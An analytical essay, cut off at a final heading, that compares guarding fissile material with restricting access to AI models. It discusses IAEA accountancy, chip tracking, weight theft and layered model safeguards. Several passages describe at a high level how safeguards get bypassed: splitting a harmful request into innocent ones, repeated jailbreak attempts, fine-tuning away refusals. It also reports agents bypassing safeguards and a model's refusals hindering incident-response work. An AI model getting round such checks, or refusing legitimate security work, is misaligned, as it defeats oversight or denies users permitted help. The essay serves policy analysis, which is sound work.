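# Controlling access to AI capabilities compared with controlling fissile material

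## How nuclear material is guarded and how access to AI models is restricted

Governments keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and from most other governments, mainly by guarding fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosive. The material is scarce, making it requires specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh it. Developers of artificial intelligence, together with some governments, have begun to control access to something much less tangible, the capabilities of AI models. They restrict who may use a model and which requests it will fulfil, because the most capable models can help a virologist or a network engineer and might give the same help to someone who wants to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid.

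Some strategists treat guarding nuclear material and restricting access to AI models as parts of one policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, to protect trained models from theft, and to push AI companies to detect and block malicious use. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of each practice, and guarding nuclear material works less neatly than its reputation suggests.

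### Why a bomb needs scarce material

In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every type of nuclear weapon, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear ones, needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two in common use are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The US National Academies conclude that mastery of the explosive chain reaction, including possession of enough material for one, determines who can make nuclear weapons. "Mastery" could include know-how as well as material.

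Both materials have to be manufactured. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, and only the second of these can sustain a chain reaction. The two are isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different masses, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. An enrichment plant separates them physically, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched once the share of uranium-235 reaches 20%. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors create it when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work has to be done behind heavy shielding.

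One such plant, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and could recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium from it, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported after a visit. By 2013 the Japanese government and private companies had spent more than $21 billion on it and delayed its opening 19 times, according to a Dow Jones report cited by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Rokkasho is a commercial plant, though, and a weapons programme could use a much smaller one because it needs only kilograms of plutonium. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, points out in the magazine Asterisk that countries of modest means, among them Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb once they were determined enough. Making the material is therefore difficult for a state but possible. A terrorist group has no realistic prospect of building an enrichment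 plant, and would have to steal the material or get it from a state.

Plants of this kind also leave evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) swab surfaces for stray particles, and the agency buys satellite images. By its own count, it collected 600 environmental samples and acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023. But inspectors can use evidence only if they can get to it. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while under inspection, and the IAEA grasped its extent only in the 1990s. In June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. A year later inspectors still did not know precisely where it was, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the IAEA's board.

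### Who does the guarding

The legal basis for nuclear controls is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology, and the other members promised not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspection by the IAEA. Robichaud's Asterisk essay compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Controls became stricter after India's nuclear test of 1974, when the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Group's guidelines set conditions on exports of nuclear material, reactors and reprocessing plants, and on "dual-use" goods, which are ordinary industrial items that could make a major contribution to a bomb. The guidelines are voluntary, and members enforce them through their own export laws.

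The IAEA verifies that governments keep their promises to use their nuclear material peacefully. It reports that 191 states had inspection agreements in force by the middle of 2025. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, according to a later IAEA summary. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, stresses that the Agency has no formal authority over theft by terrorists or criminals. Each state is responsible for preventing such theft and has to supply the fences, armed guards, employee checks and secure lorries.

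More than half of the thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material that states have reported to the IAEA since 1993 happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was close to 70% (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). The database behind those figures also covers radioisotopes and contaminated material that nobody could turn into a nuclear explosive, so the figures help show where protection is weak but don't measure how much bomb material has gone missing.

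Control of nuclear material depends far more on national guarding than the fame of international inspectors suggests. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that at the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, meaning plutonium already extracted from spent fuel. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium is in weapons or available for them. Of the plutonium, 430 tonnes is not available for weapons, mostly because its owners have declared it civilian or pledged it to other uses.

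International inspection or monitoring covers less than 8 tonnes of the uranium and about 165 tonnes of the plutonium, together roughly a tenth of the world total. This share may be too high, because it includes some 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor under a 1997 agreement but, in the Panel's view, probably does not inspect at present. The other nine-tenths belongs to nuclear-armed states, and the rest of the world has to rely on them to guard it and keep accurate records.

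### Counting it by the kilogram

Where inspectors have access, they measure material in significant quantities. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for material lost in processing, and it is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

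For each kind of material, the Agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts, and aims to detect any removal in about that time. The detection goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which allows longer goals in states where the Agency has concluded that nothing is hidden.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into metal parts | Goal for detecting a removal |
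|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg plutonium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | One to three months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

The method for noticing is material accountancy, and it resembles a shop's stocktaking. The inspector takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end:

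MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X everything that came in, Y everything that went out, and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF is the "material unaccounted for". If a store opens with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If only 108 kg is measured, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

A count of whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, should match the records exactly, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation. Material is harder to account for at reprocessing plants, which dissolve the fuel and pump it as a liquid. Some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error, so the records never match the measurements perfectly. The question is how large a theft could go undetected within the measurement error.

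In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked this out for a plant of Rokkasho's size, and Lyman retells the calculation. The smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect is

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative measurement error and A the amount of plutonium that passes through between one stocktaking and the next. The factor 3.29 comes from two demands on the alarm. Honest error should set it off no more than 5% of the time, which places the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero (a standard deviation being the typical size of the error). And a real loss should set it off 95% of the time, so the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645.

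Assuming an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, Miller calculated a figure of 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities of 8 kg each. This implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year, a little under Rokkasho's maximum. At that throughput, a 1% error is 75 kg, or nine significant quantities. On the same assumptions, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time if someone removed one significant quantity during the year, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

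More frequent stocktaking helps because it shrinks A. By the formula alone, a monthly count would reduce E to about 20 kg, which is still more than two significant quantities. Better instruments would also help, but the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary still lists 1% as the expected error at a plutonium reprocessing plant, a value based on operating experience in the 1970s.

Real plants have had gaps of about this size. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder clung to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator spent $100 million clearing out and replacing equipment to bring the figure below 10 kg. At Sellafield in England, a pipe in the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked for months, and an estimated 190 kg of plutonium in solution collected outside the vessels meant to hold it. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted to show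 that plants like these are too hard to inspect. The Thorp case only partly supports his argument, because the accountants noticed the problem before the safety instruments did, although it took them eight months.

For this reason the inspectors do not rely on the balance alone. They also put seals on containers and cameras in halls, so that material they have measured cannot be moved unobserved. In 2023 they verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras, the IAEA reports. These measures depend on a government letting inspectors in. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that, but they have not seen the material since. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026)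 records that the Agency reminded Tehran of its one-month goal as early as July 2025. The stock was still unaccounted for in November 2026, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The Agency can still estimate how much material it has lost track of, which nobody could do for a secret.

### What happens to a request to an AI model

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

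Developers can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Or they can keep it on their own or a cloud provider's computers and let customers send in questions through an app or an API, the interface that a customer's software uses. This is called a hosted model, and nearly everything people mean by restricting access to AI depends on it.

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model how to grow a dangerous virus. The customer has already given the company some information to open an account, perhaps only an email address and a card number. For sensitive uses, the company may also ask for proof of identity or employer, a practice that banks call "know your customer". An input filter may screen the question before it reaches the main model. The filter is usually a smaller model that only scores text for signs of danger, and it can block the request.

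If the question gets through, the model may refuse to answer. Developers train models to do this by giving them many harmful requests and rewarding refusals. But refusal is a learned tendency, and an unusually worded request may not trigger it. Many services therefore also run an output filter, which checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Companies also look for suspicious patterns across an account's history. Someone who knows that a blunt question will fail may ask twenty innocent ones and combine the answers, and a filter that checks one message at a time will not catch this. Companies can respond by suspending the account, banning its owner or going to the police.

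The same question may come from a vaccine laboratory. A security engineer who tests a hospital's network needs to know much of what an attacker needs to know. To serve such people, a developer can set up tiers of trusted users, who get a model with fewer restrictions after proving who they are and what they do. Developers have mostly drawn up these tiers themselves, though a US order of June 2026 raised the question of whether a government can decide who uses a model.

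Hendrycks and colleagues class training a model to refuse as a "tame" problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success. They class verifying customers' identities, and giving companies a reason to do so, as "wicked" problems, because each attempted solution tends to create new problems.

Filters involve the same trade-off as plutonium accounting, but at a much larger scale. A 5% false alarm rate leads to one needless investigation every twenty years, on average, at a plant that takes stock once a year. The same rate would block about 50,000 innocent requests a day at a service that receives a million. The developer has to make the filter far less sensitive, and even then most of the requests it blocks will be harmless. For example, a hypothetical filter might block one in a thousand innocent requests and 19 out of 20 malicious ones. If 20 of the day's million requests are malicious,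 it will block 19 of them along with about 1,000 innocent requests from people such as students, nurses and novelists. A similar imbalance arises wherever malicious users are rare, which is one reason developers want to know who is asking.

Every layer except the trained refusal runs on the host's computers, outside the model. Publishing the model's weights removes those layers. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without an account, filters or a record of their questions. The refusals remain because the model learned them in training, but the new owner can weaken or remove them by retraining it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can correct the copy on its own servers but cannot recall or change the copies people have downloaded.

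Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* groups protecting them with controlling chips and policing use. The stocktaking equation doesn't help here, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. Defenders have to detect the copying itself by monitoring the network and staff.

### Two meanings of "safeguards"

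Nuclear specialists and AI developers use the word "safeguards" for different things. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and account bans that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

Nuclear safeguards do not directly prevent material from being taken. An inspector who finds 8 kg missing cannot bring it back, and the IAEA describes the purpose as assurance to other countries and deterrence "through the risk of early detection". Model safeguards are meant to prevent harm by withholding the answer. The two also differ in who runs them. An outside body uses nuclear safeguards to check on governments, while a company uses model safeguards to check on its customers, and that company usually also built the model and earns money from its use.

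The closest nuclear counterparts to a filter or an identity check are the guard at the gate and the official who refuses an export licence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare only the control of chips to the control of fissile material. They compare AI companies' safeguards against misuse to the screening done by firms that make DNA to order, which check each order for the sequences of known pathogens.

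A true counterpart of nuclear safeguards would be an independent inspectorate that visits AI developers and tests their claims about security and misuse. Robichaud, in Asterisk, doubted that inspectors would know what to look for. The IAEA can do its work because specialists agree on which nuclear activities bring a country closer to a bomb and on how to monitor them. He saw no such agreement about which AI activities are unsafe.

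## The case for guarding AI as weapons material is guarded

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues called for an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee AI. Researchers had already been comparing AI with nuclear technology for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works, including one from 2015, that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

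These works draw on different parts of nuclear history and policy. Some study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and argued about keeping their results secret. Others take up deterrence, treaties or the safety rules for reactors. Proposals such as Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, borrow the idea of controlling a scarce input. Under this plan, member countries would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs, such as advanced chips, from countries that stay outside.

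Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help, since AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, and is hard to detect. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) blames nuclear analogies for steering AI policy off course. Hatz replies that most authors who draw the comparison do not need the two to be closely alike, because nuclear history still gives them a vocabulary and a record of failures to learn from, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of using history as a source of ideas, but it does little to support copying the controls themselves, which Hatz accepts would require close similarity.

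*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes copying the controls on fissile material for AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals would fear for their survival. They could sabotage the project by hacking its data centre or, at the extreme, bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to restrain governments much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. It works on their intent, because a government with a great deal to lose will usually hesitate.

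Terrorists are less predictable, and some have nothing that others could threaten, so a policy aimed at them has to limit what they can do. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group guided by a capable AI model might do far worse, above all with a pathogen, which spreads by itself. They report that by early 2025 some leading models without safeguards against biological weapons scored above experts on several virology tests. Answering test questions is much easier than growing a virus, so the scores are better evidence of the models' knowledge than of what a cult could do with it.

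The argument also holds only if wide access helps attackers more than defenders. If everyone has the same model, a hospital's security team can use it to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a technology which favours defence should spread freely, but they hold that biology and critical infrastructure favour attack. An engineered pathogen could spread faster than anyone could develop a treatment, and power and water companies often run software with known flaws for years, partly because they cannot interrupt service to update it. They make an exception for constantly updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Their reasoning therefore supports restricting a model's skill in virology more strongly than its skill in finding flaws in web browsers.

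### What the strategy asks for

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three "levers": compute security for chips, information security for model weights, and AI security for models that the public can use.

The aim of compute security is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Few companies can make the chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium. The amount of computing used for a model also largely determines its capability, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks.

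A seller of advanced chips would need a licence listing the chips, their recipient and any intended transfer. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption as long as they reported every resale and relocation. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Between visits, they would monitor the chips with tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors also use. When a chip became obsolete, officials would verify that its owner had scrapped it.

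Manufacturers can also program chips, which nobody can do with uranium. A chip could help prove its location by exchanging signals with several landmarks at known positions. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the landmark. That is usually enough to tell whether it is in the right country. A chip that had crossed the wrong border, or had failed to renew its authorisation, could then shut itself down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, but not to end smuggling, which already happens.

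Information security has to guard against leaks by employees as well as attacks by hackers. Officials in a hostile country might pressure a visiting researcher to disclose secrets before letting them leave. Another researcher might leak a model because they believe technology should be free to all. Some remedies are office routine, such as locking screens and giving access to the weights only to people who need it. Others require governments to let companies vet applicants more thoroughly, and to share intelligence about hackers' methods and about people whom AI companies have dismissed as serious security risks. One suggestion is that companies announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief would hesitate to use stolen weights. *After Mythos*, a more recent set of proposals from the think tank IAPS, would have the US National Security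 Agency offer voluntary threat detection to developers and data centres that hold the weights of the most advanced models.

These controls don't work if the developer publishes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against releasing open-weight models above certain levels of ability, and they suggest the level of an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because rival governments recognised a common interest in stopping the spread of such weapons. The ban would apply only to publishing the weights, so a developer could still build and host a model with these skills.

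AI security covers the next stage, when the public starts to use the hosted model. It includes the refusals, filters and identity checks that some services already have, along with circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Governments would also have to stress-test model safeguards, partly because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified, and a company cannot easily test whether its model reveals classified information that the company has never seen.

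Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the nuclear precedent on licensing. A nuclear reactor needs government approval before it can operate, but they would not require this of AI models, because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They prefer liability rules that would presume a developer partly responsible if someone misused its model to cause great harm. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep improving their safeguards without officials telling them how.

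Liability is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, however. A court can take no more from a company than the company is worth, and an epidemic could do many times that much damage. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what their operators would have to pay after an accident. The nuclear precedent therefore combines capped liability with licensing, which Hendrycks and colleagues would do without.

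Developers have voluntarily adopted parts of this programme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Common elements include securing model weights and restricting how people can use a dangerous model.

### What a host can do that a uranium supplier cannot

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about a "cookbook" for biological weapons, which anyone could exploit indefinitely once it was public. Researchers and small companies go without a useful tool in the meantime, but the developer can release the weights whenever it likes. This asymmetry is a strong reason for caution while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The House of Commons Business,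 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists irreversible release as one of ten gaps in the regulation of AI.

A hosted model avoids the problem because the host provides answers but keeps the model. A nuclear supplier doing the same would keep the uranium and sell only the electricity, but real suppliers deliver fuel. If the buyer later breaks its promises, the supplier can refuse further shipments and demand the old ones back, but it cannot make the delivered uranium stop working. An AI company can immediately end a customer's use of the model by closing the account.

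The host can also log every request, without the measurement error that can hide a theft of plutonium. If the police arrest someone on suspicion of planning an attack, investigators can read exactly what the suspect asked and what the model answered, and the company can search its other accounts for the same pattern. But logs don't record people's intentions, so a student and a poisoner may leave similar traces. The host also cannot withdraw an answer it has already given, so banning an attacker after he has learned what he needed achieves very little.

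Withdrawing access also makes it easier to live with imperfect model safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for any layer of defence to be airtight. They picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Suppose that a malicious request has to pass four layers, each of which stops 80% of such requests independently of the others. The chance of passing all four is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. An attacker can try again, though, and after n attempts the chance of at least one success is

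P = 1 − (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is about 1.6% for ten attempts and about 80% for a thousand. A host that closes an account after ten suspicious requests keeps the user's chance near 1.6%, if identity checks stop the user from opening another account.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because real layers are not independent. A request worded to get past one filter may well get past a similar one.

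Customers may also dislike a supplier that can cut them off. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that if access to American models seems liable to end suddenly, companies and governments may turn to Chinese or other foreign ones. It also mentions an advanced model whose refusals hindered digital forensics and incident response, the work of investigating and containing a hack. When a customer switches to a foreign model, the American host can no longer log what that customer does or stop it.

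Rival governments might still cooperate, because none of them gains if terrorists obtain a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for its own survival, and later helped secure Soviet weapons material. They argue that the United States should want China to keep track of its chips, just as it wants Russia to keep track of its uranium.

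The history is less encouraging than they make it sound. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with uniting the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty's promises concern which states may have the bomb, not theft. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, finds that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping other states from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint. Hatz also notes that critics have accused the nuclear system of deepening the division between a club of advanced countries and everyone else, and could make the same complaint about AI controls.

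### Stolen weights and failing model safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call it "implausible" that AI companies could protect their model weights from a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the company would still have to move everyone else to an isolated site. So they set a lower standard of keeping out well-resourced terrorist groups and stopping employees who might leak a model on principle.

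This standard fits the aim of keeping AI from terrorists, but the paper gives little attention to one consequence. If Chinese spies copied an American model, keeping the copy from terrorists would depend on China securing it and choosing not to publish it. A government has a reason to hold on to plutonium, since giving some away leaves it with less. It could share a model and still have its own copy, and each new holder could leak it.

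Adversaries may not need to steal a model to gain its capabilities. IAPS considers it "only a matter of time" before they match Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to a limited group. Expectations like this lead the policy researcher Helen Toner to see restriction as a way to gain time.

Mythos also shows how outsiders can gain access to a model without taking its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack article, reports that an unauthorised group reached the preview version in April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened its limited-release programme, through access the company had given a contractor. If the report is right, Anthropic lost control of who was using its model. A host can recover from that by shutting off the contractor's access, but it cannot recover from a theft of the weights.

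For hosted models, controlling access then depends entirely on the model safeguards. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called these "fairly robust" and cited systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before anyone succeeded. Needing that many attempts is a serious obstacle only if the host notices them and bans whoever is making them. The newest evidence suggests that safeguards still cannot be relied on, since the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had bypassed them. This evidence is indirect because the incidents involved agents misbehaving rather than people seeking help with a weapon.

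Government stress tests could give a more direct answer if testers knew what to measure. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that evaluators have no agreed methods for judging a model's capability in cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The comparison in American politics

Some senators wanted controls of this kind before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In April 2024 a bipartisan group proposed federal oversight of AI hardware, development and deployment (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Energy Department, which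 also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would be responsible for the testing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, makes the comparison more explicit. It promises to treat AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials", which it lists alongside dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The document is unsigned, so its political weight is hard to judge. It reads like a campaign pitch, with complaints that companies put profit before Americans' safety and an appeal to the country's courage to do hard things.

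The proposals are more specific than the rhetoric. Federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories, would have six months to publish a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each level would require its own protections, much like the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would test protections against theft and misuse while a model was still in development. The idea comes from the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have no role in content moderation or business decisions.

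Resident examiners would be closer to a nuclear-style inspectorate than the stress tests in *Superintelligence Strategy* are. But the *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* has no provisions on tracking chips, checking customers' identities or publishing weights, so it resembles the regulation of nuclear plants more than the guarding of nuclear material.

The unsigned framework is also easier on developers than Hendrycks and colleagues, who would presume a developer partly responsible whenever someone used its model to cause great harm. The framework, which discusses liability under the heading of military and intelligence work, would penalise companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent what their systems can do. That rule would not cover a careful and honest company whose model safeguards failed.

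The government would carry the heavier burden. Hendrycks and colleagues chose liability because they doubted that most agencies could identify good practice in such a fast-moving field. The framework calls for agencies to define good practice for each level within six months, although Khan had found in June that evaluators did not yet agree on how to measure two of the three dangers on the scale.

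## The case that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium

Several specialists in nuclear and military policy think that plans to guard AI like nuclear material start from the wrong model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue this most directly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They were answering people such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had held up the IAEA as an example for AI. Their main argument runs as follows:

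1. The system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons is in essence an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear materials to countries that want energy and refuse them to countries that want bombs.
2. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
3. AI has no input of that kind.
4. A system modelled on the nuclear one is therefore unlikely to work for AI.

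Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. Fissile material is excludable because few can make it and its owners can lock it up. Horowitz and Kahn say that nothing in AI is as excludable. Their conclusion follows from their premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true and how much of what AI developers now do counts as "a system modelled on the nuclear one".

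### Whether suppliers can withhold anything essential

Horowitz and Kahn regard computer chips as the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, but smugglers have brought large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. More efficient methods may also let developers do more with fewer chips. Technical knowledge is even harder to control because people can copy it without limit. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

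Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, raises another problem, measurement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can set a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody can set an equivalent number of chips, because data quality, training methods and model design also matter. If better methods halved the computing needed for some dangerous ability every year, a developer could reach it after five years with one thirty-second of the original chips, and a limit set at the start would be useless.

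Supporters of chip controls have a reasonable answer to part of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments might verify rules on AI chips, accepts that chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up. But it points out that, like fissile material, chips are expensive, can be counted by inspectors, and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips to uranium, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and adds that outsiders can detect a large data centre much as they can a nuclear power station. Governments can therefore restrict access to chips to some extent and for some time. Horowitz and Kahn come close to granting this when they write that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time before competitors catch up". They object to the idea that controls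 could stop the spread of AI altogether.

Nuclear controls did not completely stop the bomb's spread either, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. If a cartel works only when nobody can get round it, the nuclear one has failed, yet most countries still have no bomb. This is partly because the system was never just a cartel. Panda describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries that gave up the bomb received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. So the first premise leaves out much of what the nuclear system does, and the second sets a standard that the system does not meet. Even a partial monopoly can delay a competitor and make its programme more expensive.

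Horowitz and Kahn are also thinking mainly of states, which can build substitutes. A government that cannot buy advanced chips can spend years and many billions making its own. Terrorist groups cannot do this, so they depend on what others sell them, publish or fail to protect. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might be unable to get a capability that any large country could develop, if everyone who had the capability kept it from the group.

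That condition is hard to meet. When Pakistan learned to enrich uranium, terrorists gained one more place they might steal it from, but they would still have had to get past the guards. When a developer outside the cartel matches a restricted model and publishes the weights, a terrorist group can download them. Terrorists can therefore get the substitutes that states and companies build much more easily in AI than in the nuclear case. How much this weakens the reply about terrorists depends on how often developers publish such models and how far the published models lag behind the best ones.

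The argument about excludability is weaker for a hosted model, because customers receive neither the inputs nor the weights. Anthropic was able to withhold its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026, even though the model could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) draws the lesson for American developers that even a flagship product can become unavailable with little warning. Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies want their models to be widely available to make a profit. However, a company that wants as many customers as possible can still refuse to serve particular ones.

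Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero are more pessimistic about privately held models. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), they write that anyone can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on dangerous examples. They infer that even companies that do not publish their models can give governments few assurances. That inference goes too far, because fine-tuning requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that the host chooses to offer and can monitor. Someone who has neither must trick the hosted model into answering. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable on AI and nuclear risk in February 2026 thought that a wide range of people could misuse AI systems in this way. A host can therefore be fairly confident of shutting out a person it has identified, but much less confident of preventing all its other customers from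 getting a particular answer.

The argument depends most on one of its three premises, that AI has no excludable input. This premise is well supported for technical knowledge and published weights, but less so for chips. It is weakest as an argument against restricting hosted models, because it concerns the inputs used to build a model, while a host controls access to the outputs. Horowitz and Kahn's argument applies to hosted models only if anyone a host shuts out can find an adequate substitute elsewhere.

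They raise this possibility only conditionally, writing that if open models that closely follow the best ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, then no small set of companies remains to be controlled. An old model may be good enough to write fraudulent emails but quite inadequate for helping with a pathogen, so whether open models are good enough has to be measured separately for each dangerous task.

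### Helpful and harmful chemistry

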